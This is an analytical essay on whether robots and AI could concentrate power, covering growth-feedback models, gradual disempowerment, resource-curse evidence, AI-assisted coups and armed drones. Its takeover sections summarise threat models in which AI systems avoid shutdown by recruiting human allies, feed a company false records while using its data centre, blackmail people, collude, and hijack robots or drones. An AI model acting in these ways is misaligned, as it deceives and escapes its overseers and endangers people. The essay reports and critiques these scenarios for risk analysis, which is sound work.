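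At present, output cannot easily produce more workers, and economies have grown at a fairly steady rate. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. AGI and robots would let a country spend its output on more labour, which produces more output, which pays for still more labour. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

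Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is the strength of the feedback. The formula describes an economy whose growth rate is always k times its output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast.

If two countries have outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01 a year, they begin by growing at 2% and 1%. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, so the leader is six times as large. After 48 years it is 26 times as large. In year 50 the formula gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so it can apply only until land, energy or materials run short.

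Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The United States has about 25% of world output, and the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States might pass half through its lead in AI, much as Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25% to about 73%.

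Even a country that large could not easily make everything it needs. The equipment and skills for making advanced chips are spread over several countries, and a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output to a third of its previous level. Forethought answers that a country on course for dominance might accept the loss, or withdraw from trade gradually.

The essay gives more weight to the spread of technology. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, which is how Japan and China once grew faster than the United States. Robots are especially hard to keep secret because a rival can buy one and take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would also want to sell their services to factories in Germany and elsewhere. Those factories would then build the new robots and the generation after them.

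The robot trade in 2026 supports this objection. China exported robots to 148 countries in the first quarter, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). CSIS describes the United States as strong in robotics research and software but weak in production, where China is strongest. Neither country could soon run the whole loop from output to robots and back without the other's suppliers.

Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Companies that profit from exports and citizens who value open trade would resist. Forethought suggests that such an effort might come from an alliance that wants to contain authoritarian rivals, or from a small group that has already taken over the leading country in a coup. In the coup case, power would first concentrate within the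 country, which would then make it possible for that country to outgrow the others.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models when an early lead lasts. The model tracks the gaps between two competing blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Some forces, such as copying, shrink these gaps, while others widen them. A bloc that uses more AI learns to make it better, better AI is worth using more widely, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The lead fades if the forces that shrink the gaps are stronger, and otherwise it grows by itself.

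Nobody knows how strong these forces would be, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months. The lead faded in only about 20% of the runs. The leader ended up at least 100 times richer within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment.

These percentages are weaker evidence about the real world than they seem. One of the random values, which ranges from −0.3 to 0.5, determines whether a lead in AI quality shrinks or grows by itself. Any value above zero makes the leader pull away, so the range Sytsma chose causes about five in eight runs to diverge. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had this self-reinforcing AI progress.

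The remaining 1,500 or so of the 4,000 runs had no self-reinforcing AI progress, so they are more relevant to robots with human-level AI. The leader became 100 times richer in only 82 of them, or about 5%. In nearly all of the 82, the leader used its extra income to buy hardware faster than its rival could. Even this may overstate the danger from such robots, because the model assumes AI that can replace all human labour and leaves out alliances against the leader.

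A follower also has more time to respond when AI does not improve itself. Sytsma reran the cases that had ended in a hundredfold gap, this time letting the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and other hardware once the leader was five times richer. The strongest restrictions kept the gap below a hundredfold in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of cases with it.

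## The case that the main danger is lost bargaining power

Robots could leave a few people with unchecked power even if nobody planned it. Employers would buy robots because they cost less than staff, governments would tax the profits, and eventually neither would need most of the population. On this view, this is more likely than a coup because every step would be legal and most would be profitable, whereas coup plotters would have to avoid detection.

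*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, gives the most general version of the argument. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because states and employers depend on them. The paper suggests that this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

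*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on money, comparing AI to oil because a government that can live on income from machines has little reason to educate its people or keep them content. Both works are mainly about AI that can do nearly all mental work. Robots that build robots may be less capable than that, but the argument applies to any machines that replace enough workers.

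### How people would lose their influence

Suppose a country's employers begin to buy general-purpose robots. The argument then has five steps:

1. Employers need fewer people. A port replaces its dockworkers, who can't find similar work because farms and building firms are buying robots too.
2. Wages bring in less tax, so the government depends more on the companies that own the robots.
3. Strikes lose their force. If the remaining dockworkers walk out, the robots keep unloading ships.
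4. People have a weaker claim on the state. A government that pays for a school today gets some of the money back when the pupils grow up and pay tax. It gets nothing back from people who will never have jobs.
5. Rulers have less to fear. A president who cancels an election today risks unrest that stops production and empties the treasury, but robots would go on producing.

People might see this happening and still find it hard to stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a company that kept its human staff would lose business to rivals using cheaper machines, and that a country that held back could fall behind its neighbours. The companies that profited would also have more money to lobby against limits on automation. Wages might give little warning, since a simplified model in the paper has them rising at first and then collapsing before automation is complete.

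Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia gets 75%. If other governments came to depend on AI companies and their customers as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that people were losing their economic importance. It wouldn't prove that people had lost political influence, because Norway is one of the world's most democratic countries.

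Drago and Laine dispute the common reply that some jobs are safe because customers will always want a human. Most parents, for example, would prefer a human teacher, but Drago and Laine argue that this preference won't help if nobody pays for the school, and a government with no use for educated workers has less reason to pay.

### Why physical work matters

Software may take over desk jobs well before robots can do manual work. Drago and Laine thought in 2025 that capable robots were further off than AGI, and that some office workers would move into manual jobs. Until capable robots arrived, people would keep a good deal of influence, because they would still be needed to repair power lines, drive diggers and lift patients out of bed. A strike by electricians could shut down the data centres running the software that had replaced office workers.

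Some of these jobs give people more influence than others. Maintenance workers can bring an economy to a halt within days, so even a dictator has to keep them fairly content. Care workers have less power over production, but a government that let care collapse would anger nearly every family. If robots could also do this work, rulers and employers would no longer need anything from most people.

Robots would also make it easier to support people who had lost their jobs. Drago and Laine cite economic models in which growth is too slow to pay for a widespread basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, until general-purpose robots arrive. A government might therefore be able to afford generous payments only at about the time it lost its economic reason to make them.

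This process requires far more robots than a coup might, because employers in a large country would need many millions of them before most workers lost their bargaining power. The people who still planned production and dealt with whatever the robots couldn't handle could become very influential. A ruler might also pay them well and neglect everyone else.

### Rulers and the supporters they need

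Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, use a theory of why rulers look after some people and neglect others. It assumes that all leaders depend on a "winning coalition", the people whose support they need to stay in office. In a democracy these are millions of voters, while in a dictatorship they may be a few hundred generals and officials. A leader can reward them with private goods such as cash and contracts, which only supporters receive, or with public goods such as clean water and a free press, which benefit everyone.

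A ruler with $1 billion to spend could give 1,000 supporters $1 million each, which would probably keep them loyal. If the ruler needed 10 million supporters, each would get only $100, and they would benefit more if the money went to hospitals and roads. Leaders who need few supporters therefore tend to spend less on the public.

The source of the money matters as well. In the theory, a government's budget has to satisfy

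R + N·r·f(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

The left side is the government's income. R is revenue that doesn't depend on the public's work, such as oil money or foreign aid. The rest comes from N taxpayers, who each produce f(g) and pay a share r of it in tax. They produce more when the government provides more public goods, g. The right side is spending on public goods, at a price p, and on a private reward z for each of the W supporters.

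The theory predates the worry about robots but applies easily to them. Taxes on robot companies would work much like R. Schools and hospitals would add less to output, so the government would have less reason to pay for them. A ruler who replaced officials and police with robots would also have fewer supporters to reward.

A ruler's source of revenue matters especially during unrest. Free speech and free assembly make people more productive, but they also help people organise a revolt. The theory predicts that a ruler who lives on taxes will respond to growing unrest by offering the public more, whereas a ruler with plenty of oil money and few essential supporters can silence people and still have enough revenue.

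Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They scored each country on its civil liberties, the number of radios and general strikes, and whether it reported its tax revenue, then looked at the score five years later. Where unrest was growing and the ruler needed very few supporters, extra oil or aid income worth 10% of GDP lowered the later score by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest effect. Where leaders needed many supporters, the extra income made no significant difference. Under the theory, oil should have had no effect where unrest was declining, but its estimated effect there was at least as large.

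The number of supporters a ruler needs is also hard to measure. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, re-examined 70 results from an earlier book on the theory. The book's measure of coalition size was closely correlated with ordinary measures of democracy, and its statistical method attributed any effect they shared to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy properly, 33 of the 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed. Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of the method but presented new tests and maintained that coalition size matters.

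Who is right may not matter much for the argument about robots. Income that doesn't depend on the public seems to do the most harm where few people choose the leader, whether large coalitions or some other feature of democracy protects against that harm.

### What oil did to democracy

No country has yet replaced most of its workers, so the closest test is countries whose governments rely on oil revenue. Drago and Laine's comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea shows that this money lets a ruler neglect the public but doesn't force him to. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both were desperately poor when their long-serving autocrats took power in the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

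Fear of revolt may explain why some Gulf autocrats were generous. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would restrain a ruler with advanced AI, who could spot plots early and perhaps use autonomous drones against an uprising. If they are right, people would lose the power to threaten a revolt as well as a strike.

Larger studies have reached different conclusions about whether oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that earlier studies covered fairly short periods and might have credited oil with effects that came from other lasting differences between countries. They followed countries over time using data from 1800 to 2006 and found no evidence that resource wealth held democracy back.

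Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The big oil change* and concluded that this might be true before the 1970s but not afterwards. Since about 1980, oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy. They think this is because governments in developing countries captured the profits from their oil during the 1970s. The political scientist Ranjit Lall later filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates, and his results supported Andersen and Ross.

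If this argument is right, it matters a great deal who receives the income from robots. Robot profits would be most like oil money if a few companies earned them and the government depended on those companies for revenue, and much less like it if millions of people owned the robots.

Oil also allows a test in the opposite direction, because when wells run dry, governments need their people's taxes again. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production had declined for at least ten years. Ten years after production peaked, 33 of them had become more democratic. Many countries without oil also became more democratic in recent decades, but after 15 years the former oil producers' democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points more than the general trend, and the larger producers' scores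 by about 20 points more. This is good evidence for the bargaining-power argument, although falling oil income can also cause an economic crisis that brings down a government for other reasons.

The evidence is stronger for dictatorships than for democracies. Ross's 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. By analogy, robots would mainly help dictators stay in power. But the analogy may understate the danger, because oil states still need soldiers, police and office staff, and robots and software might replace many of them.

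### Soldiers, skilled workers and the vote

If people gain rights when rulers need them, changes in warfare should have changed politics. Drago and Laine give the ancient example of bronze weapons, which were very effective but scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors dominated the battlefield. Iron later allowed states to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Cheap robots might not have the same effect as cheap iron, because one owner could field a thousand robots without the soldiers that iron weapons required.

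Modern wars offer some support too. Britain conscripted millions of men during the First World War, and in 1918 it gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and many women over 30. The United States raised its top income tax rate from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Both changes fit the idea that governments have to offer something to the people they send to fight. But campaigners had demanded wider voting rights for decades, and the American government needed the money.

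The need for soldiers probably strengthens a demand for the vote that people are already making, but people can win the vote without it, and it doesn't guarantee that they will. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without wanting them as soldiers, while the Soviet Union conscripted millions of people and never allowed them a free election.

The need for skilled workers may have a similar effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, whose authoritarian governments had to invest in education and the rule of law. Both became democracies within two generations. A government that could buy robots instead might never make that investment.

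### What people would still have

Machines have displaced workers for two centuries, and democracy spread over the same period. The share of American national income that goes to workers has stayed at around 60% for over a century, despite tractors and assembly lines. *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that each earlier machine did a narrow set of tasks, so people could move on to others. This is a good answer if machines can do nearly everything, but it is weaker for robots with AI at or below human level, which could leave plenty of work in planning, supervision and dealing with other people. How much bargaining power people lose therefore depends heavily on how many tasks the robots can do.

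*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. But progress might well be interrupted, because millions of newly unemployed people could still vote, and they could demand limits on automation while employers still needed many other workers.

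People who lose their jobs can no longer strike, but they can still vote. The oil studies suggest this matters, since well-established democracies have mostly coped with oil money. But voting gives people power only if officials count the votes and the losers leave office. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that elections might continue while governments paid less attention to them, because governments would lose less by rolling back civil liberties. Property rights have much the same weakness, because a court can protect someone's house only if the police obey it. Votes and laws would be far less reliable if rulers could also replace the police and soldiers who enforce them.

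Pensioners are a counterexample to the claim that people need jobs to have political influence. Few of them work, yet democratic governments are very reluctant to cut their pensions. But pensioners live among workers who pay for those pensions and hope to retire themselves. American Social Security, for example, gets most of its money from taxes on wages, which robots would reduce. The nearest precedent for a whole population of pensioners may be the richest Gulf monarchies, where foreigners do most of the work and citizens live comfortably but cannot vote their rulers out.

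Wide ownership of robots would address the problem more directly, because people would have an income that came from neither an employer nor the state. A basic income would not do this. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that when the state supports everyone, it gains economic power over them. People who owned the robots could also strike, in effect, by withdrawing them from work. But they would need real control of the machines, and a manufacturer that can change a robot's software remotely might be able to keep it working. A government with an obedient security force could also seize the robots.

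It is also unclear how ownership would become widespread. Drago and Laine draw on a history of inequality in which large reductions came from wars, revolutions, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate policy. A country can at least share new wealth, as Norway did by putting its oil money into a public fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil. A country that wanted to do the same with robots would probably have to set up the fund while its workers could still strike.

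## The case that a takeover would come before robots are common

AI software could reach every office in a country long before employers buy enough robots to deprive most people of their bargaining power. Some people who worry about AI therefore expect someone to use software to take power before robots are common.

AI will probably master mental work before physical work. A takeover could therefore come before robots are common, but only if mental work, with help from people and existing machines, is enough to seize a state. Whether it is enough depends partly on who is trying to seize power, because a politician who uses AI has different needs from an AI system with aims of its own.

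### Why mental work comes first

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, gives several reasons to expect AI to automate mental work before physical work. AI can learn office work from documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings, whereas data on physical work is expensive to gather. Desk work also happens entirely inside a computer, which avoids mechanical problems such as slipping, jamming and wear. And AI research, which would speed up AI itself, covers a narrower range of tasks than physical labour.

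Forethought also expects physical growth to be slower once it starts. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency. At those rates, after four years a dollar spent on AI would buy about 64 times as much (four times from better chips and 16 times from better algorithms), while a dollar spent on robots would buy only two to 16 times as much.

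Robots also take longer to multiply than software does. Even with a perfect humanoid design, a company would need years to make millions of robots, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train.

Even simple robots that work well can spread slowly. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could keep itself running without people. Lee recalls visiting a university where a company called Starship used boxes on wheels to deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later, the company is much bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profits held them back.

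Events so far fit the predicted order. Binder wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, while much of the demand for humanoid robots came from shops and theme parks.

### How people could seize power without robots

People have always overthrown governments without robots. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's report on coups. Heads of state have also gained unchecked power from inside the political system, by weakening courts, legislatures and other bodies that could stop them. AI software could help people seize power in either of these ways.

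Political strategy is the most obvious use. A president with much better AI than anyone else could use it to win elections by large margins, aim disinformation at particular voters, find loopholes in the constitution, and remove checks on presidential power one at a time in ways that look innocent.

AI could also let a government use powers it already has but lacks the staff to use fully. Suppose a tax office can investigate only one company in a hundred. With AI inspectors it could investigate them all, and the president could have it prosecute only those that gave money to the opposition, though every prosecution might be lawful.

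Today, some officials given such an order would stall, refuse or tell a journalist. AI officials that always obeyed would remove this check. Forethought is especially worried about this in bodies that exist to restrain the government, such as electoral commissions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the problem extends to villainous but legal plans. Human staff often obstruct those too, so training AI officials to follow the law would not fully replace the human check.

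Software might help most in the first hours of a military coup, when soldiers are judging which side will win. Coups often succeed because the plotters make success look inevitable. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few senior officers hack it and use it to tell everyone simultaneously that the coup has broad support and is nearly complete. The officers then take the main government buildings without serious resistance.

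Some of these methods, such as tax inspections, surveillance and censorship, need only human-level AI because they mostly require large numbers of competent clerks. Perfectly aimed election messages would need more advanced AI, because the opposition could use human-level AI advisers too. In Forethought's scenario of a president who wins landslides this way, he alone has access to AI with superhuman skill in persuasion and strategy.

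These methods reduce the number of people a usurper has to persuade, but not to zero. Officers and soldiers still have to occupy the buildings in the army scenario, and a president who dissolves parliament still needs police to keep its members out. Soldiers who stood aside because of a false message may change their minds when they learn the truth.

A ruler who took power with software alone would therefore start out much like other dictators, and a general could overthrow them in a coup. Forethought points out that a successful coup leader could later replace even loyal supporters with AI. Replacing soldiers and police would require robots. So although the takeover might come before robots, the ruler's position might not be secure until robots arrived, and opponents would have until then to reverse it.

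### Winning by numbers

An AI system that tried to take over on its own behalf would have no political party, official position or legal right to be obeyed. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely about AI risk, argues that AI could still win, even if it were no smarter than people, because there would be so many copies of it.

He starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and use it to rent computers to run more copies.

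Karnofsky argues that AI systems could avoid being turned off by recruiting human allies, through money, threats or promises, to rent property and servers for them. They could also give a company false records so that it thought they were doing its work while they used its data centre as a headquarters. From there they could break into other computers, design weapons and recruit more people.

In Karnofsky's account, the AI systems still need machines for much of their force. They hijack drones and other military equipment, or set up robots to manufacture it. Several hundred million AI systems with the skills of office workers could run a very large business and probably a good spy agency, but they could not hold a city without physical bodies. Their numbers would help them find a safe base where they could acquire those bodies.

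The argument also assumes that the copies work together against people. This is plausible for copies of one system, which would share the same training and might share the same flaw. It is less plausible if rival companies run different systems, some of which remain loyal and help people defend themselves. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among companies doesn't help if their AI systems side with each other. That is true, but human-level systems made by competitors would have to find a way to agree without anyone noticing.

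### Superintelligence with borrowed hands

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, think an AI could act in the world without building a robot first. In "How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?", part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that it could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask for help. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

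People have already acted on AI output and even sided with an AI. When OpenAI switched off an AI model called GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, partly because it had flattered them. In another case, a language model accidentally drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist. These cases show that software can easily attract supporters and move crowds. They are much weaker evidence about whether people would break the law or risk their lives for it, since attending a parade takes an evening at most.

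Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a sufficiently capable AI system could take control of existing robots too, by hacking them or deceiving their operators. Companies might even put AI in charge of their robot fleets. But Yudkowsky and Soares also find it plausible that a superintelligence would need no robots, only a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory. This version of the software-first argument depends entirely on the AI being far more capable than any human scientist, because a human-level system with two assistants would be about as dangerous as a small group of skilled people.

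Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on the forecast *AI 2027*, expects superintelligence to come first and robots to follow quickly. He told 80,000 Hours that AI companies are trying to automate their own research before other jobs. If they succeed, their systems could become superintelligent while most people are still working much as they do today. The companies or their AI systems would then need machines that can act in the physical world, whether the goal was to make money, strengthen their country or take over.

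In *AI 2027*, building the robot economy takes about a year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues started from how fast countries have transformed their industries in wartime, as when American car factories switched to making bombers. They guessed that superintelligence could transform industry about five times faster. Kokotajlo reasons that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. When Rodriguez, the interviewer, asked how much regulation, lobbying and people's slowness to adopt new technology would delay this, Kokotajlo answered "enormously" and said that without such delays it would take less than a year.

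The wartime examples are good evidence that factories can change their products quickly when a government cares enough. The estimate of a fivefold speed-up has much weaker support, because it is extrapolated from one businessman to a kind of mind nobody has observed. Building a factory also involves waiting for concrete to set and machines to arrive, and even a brilliant manager can only partly avoid these delays.

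Kokotajlo's scenario gives more support to the claim that superintelligence will come before robots than to the claim that a takeover will. He lists taking over the world among the uses of robots, which suggests that an AI system might build them before it moved openly against people. But control could be settled earlier and less visibly. Kokotajlo argues that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their best systems, about ten AI minds would make almost every important decision. Whoever controlled those systems could decide how robots would be used before any factory had made them.

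### People as a substitute for robots

After very capable software arrives but before robots do, people still have to do physical work such as laying cables and carrying boxes. In AI-directed human labour, a worker wears a camera and an earpiece, or carries a phone, while an AI system watches and explains each step. Kokotajlo imagines a superintelligence coaching people who know nothing about construction through every part of a building job, and compares such a worker to a "moist robot".

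AI could advise individual workers, find improvements for a whole factory and coordinate people at many sites. Because this requires progress only in software, Forethought expects it to come before fully automated factories. By multiplying three factors, Forethought estimates that it could raise physical output about tenfold. A version of *The Industrial Explosion* posted on a discussion forum suggests that this increase could happen within a few years.

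| Source of extra output | Estimated increase | Basis for the estimate | Why it may be too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average | Advice can't supply strength or a steady hand |
| Better-run firms | About 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average | Top firms may also have better machines and staff |
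| More manual workers | About 2 times | Office workers who lose their jobs could move into manual work | New workers need tools, machines and somewhere to work |

The product is 12, which Forethought treats as roughly ten because the figures are uncertain. The factors may also overlap. If top firms do well partly because they hire the best workers, the estimate counts some of the same advantage twice. If better management raised output by only half, and the extra workers also raised it by only half because there weren't enough machines for them, output would rise to 4.5 times its original level. A ruler could use even that extraordinary boom to build weapons or the first robot factories.

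The increase would also happen only once, because people can work only so fast, whereas robots could keep multiplying. AI-directed human labour is therefore better suited to starting a robot economy than to replacing one.

With the earpiece, a usurper could use untrained supporters in place of experienced technicians, and workers who saw only one step of a job might not realise what it was for. But the usurper would still need their loyalty, because a person with an earpiece can take it out, go home or talk to the police. Delivery drivers already take instructions from apps, and they have gone on strike against the companies that run them.

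Lee raises this objection in his debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR. He agrees that an AI system could in principle run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. But he doesn't think people would put up with it, or at least hopes they wouldn't.

Workers might put up with constant instructions from an AI if the alternative were worse. Someone who has lost an office job may accept them in return for a good wage, just as people accept unpleasant bosses now. Following an AI's instructions about where a pipe goes is also very different from following its order to arrest a neighbour. AI-directed labour therefore looks much more promising as a way to expand production than to raise a police force.

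The number of people matters too, because a few hundred are much easier to bribe or threaten than a few million. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. She thinks thousands might eventually be enough if millions of robots did everything else. Lee disagrees, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If the robots at a mine in Chile couldn't do one task in a hundred, somebody would have to be there to do it.

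Their disagreement affects whether a takeover would come before or after robots are common. The small workforce Cotra describes, which an AI system or a dictator could coerce, would exist only after robots had become common. Before then, the workforce would be large and widely spread, and many workers could stop work together.

### What an AI system would lose without people

An AI system that killed everyone before robots were common would soon stop working too. AI Impacts, a research group, calls this suicide for the AI, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. Chips last about five to seven years, so a data centre with chips of mixed ages would also lose perhaps a sixth of them each year.

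Making new chips would be hard even with the factories intact. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. An AI system with five or six years of chips left would run out if it took that long.

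Cotra answers that companies would profit from training AI on that unwritten knowledge, so much of it might already be in the system. Cotra also argues that a very capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Either might work, but neither removes the need for robots or people, because trial and error in a chip plant still requires physical work.

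This dependence is a strong objection to the claim that AI would exterminate humanity before robots spread, but a much weaker one to the claim that AI would take over before then. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI system could rule without robots by enslaving people, and would need robots only if it wanted to do without us. In its scenario, AI takes control of one country through human puppets, spends about a year working on robots there, and then attacks other countries.

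The scenario is most likely to fail during that year. Chip plants are the main difficulty, a large robot build-up is hard to hide, and other countries could attack before the robots were ready. The AI system would also need to keep the country's people working and its human puppets obedient throughout. People who discovered that the AI was in charge could sabotage the power grid, which would hurt them but might be fatal to the AI.

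A superintelligence would be an exception if it could invent a substitute for both robots and people, such as microscopic machines that copy themselves. Cotra thinks nobody can confidently rule this out. Lee expects that a smart enough AI would eventually find such a substitute, but says it might take decades. If such machines came quickly, most of what people know about factories and supply chains would no longer matter.

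### If AI stays near human level

The software-first argument is weakest if AI becomes about as capable as people and then improves slowly. Robot makers would then have time to catch up, because Binder calculates that robots would spread within a few years of AGI even without superintelligence.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, which builds on the same calculations, gives a reason to expect only a short gap between AI that can do every remote job and AI that can operate robots. People already fly drones and operate machinery remotely, so a system that could do any remote job should be able to learn these too. The article also sorts work by what an economy would need to build its own machines. More than half of the work is unnecessary for that or can be done from a computer. Another 14% is operating vehicles and machines, reading instruments or inspecting parts, and only a third needs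 movement and skilled hands.

If this is right, mental and physical automation might arrive only a few years apart. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that most stories about an explosion in AI capability assume that powerful AI will quickly "solve robotics" without specifying what the problems are. A longer delay would give plotters with good software more time to act before robots were common, but it would also leave them dependent on human soldiers for longer. It therefore helps the software-first view only if software is enough to take and hold a country.

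Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that if progress is slow, there would be more robots for an AI system to seize by the time it was capable enough to take over. Greenblatt described one such future to 80,000 Hours in 2025 and called it a "sudden robot coup". In this scenario, the United States and China each build a vast autonomous army to compete with the other, both are pleased with the result, and then the armies take over. He said this would not require very superhuman AI.

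A lead in software might not decide the contest between countries either. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. If they could, the country leading in software would have to use that lead to take control of the others, or at least of their factories, before they built more robots than it had.

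A takeover by AI itself would probably come before robots are common only if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it within a year or two. One system, or several acting together, would also need a large lead over the AI that people use for defence. Unless the AI taking over could quickly invent a substitute for human labour, it would have to keep millions of people at work until the robots were ready.

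People could use AI to seize power without superintelligence. A president who already commands the police and can legally appoint officials might need only human-level AI and a few years without being stopped. Most police officers would still have to go along with it, so he would have a strong reason to order robots before the officers changed their minds.

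## The case that armed drones and hijacked machines are the nearer danger

Some people think that robots which can learn any job are the wrong thing to worry about, because governments can already buy cheap machines built only to watch and kill people. Factories make millions of armed drones a year, so a ruler who doubts the loyalty of the police doesn't have to wait for general-purpose robots. A related view is that the main danger is someone taking control of the cars, drones and robots that companies have already sold.

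### What drones do in Ukraine

Most of the evidence on armed machines comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine. Drones cause roughly 70–80% of the war's battlefield casualties, according to War Room (2025), a journal of the US Army War College. Many are small aircraft that carry explosives, and a pilot steers them into a target by video. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* gives a price of $500 for a combat drone.

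Estimates of how many drones Ukraine makes differ widely. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that it was producing 10 million a year and would reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Independent analysts put output at about 4 million in 2025 and expect 5 or 6 million in 2026 (TechRadar, *'More than any other country in the world'*, 2026). The gap may partly reflect the difference between capacity and output, since TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* describes the 10 million as capacity. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia makes 1.2 to 1.8 million a year (TechRadar, *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque*, 2026).

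80,000 Hours thought 10,000 obedient drones might be enough to seize power. Even on the lower estimate, Ukraine's factories make that many drones in a day. At $500 each, they would cost $5 million, which many governments and some companies could easily afford. But most of Ukraine's drones need a pilot, who can refuse to attack a parliament.

### How much people still control

Jamming is a major reason for giving drones more autonomy. A piloted drone usually depends on a radio link, and if the enemy blocks the link, the drone will probably miss unless its own software can take over.

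In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe describes drones that do some or all of the operator's work. In November 2025 a Ukrainian operator selected what was probably a Russian tank and then lost contact with the drone, whose software guided it the rest of the way. In July 2026 Russian operators chose a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as the target area and left the exact point of impact to the software. The strike killed three civilians. Russia's V2U drone can find and attack targets by itself after launch. Versions that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer carried the communications equipment that would suggest an operator was in control.

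Drones with AI functions still seem to be a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used, although McAuliffe notes nobody has reliable numbers. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister earlier in 2026, said his country had struck Crimea with a drone that chose its own targets, but had not mass-produced it. McAuliffe thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly operate on a battlefield within the next few years. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* doubts that operators will disappear even in the medium term, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone might make an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

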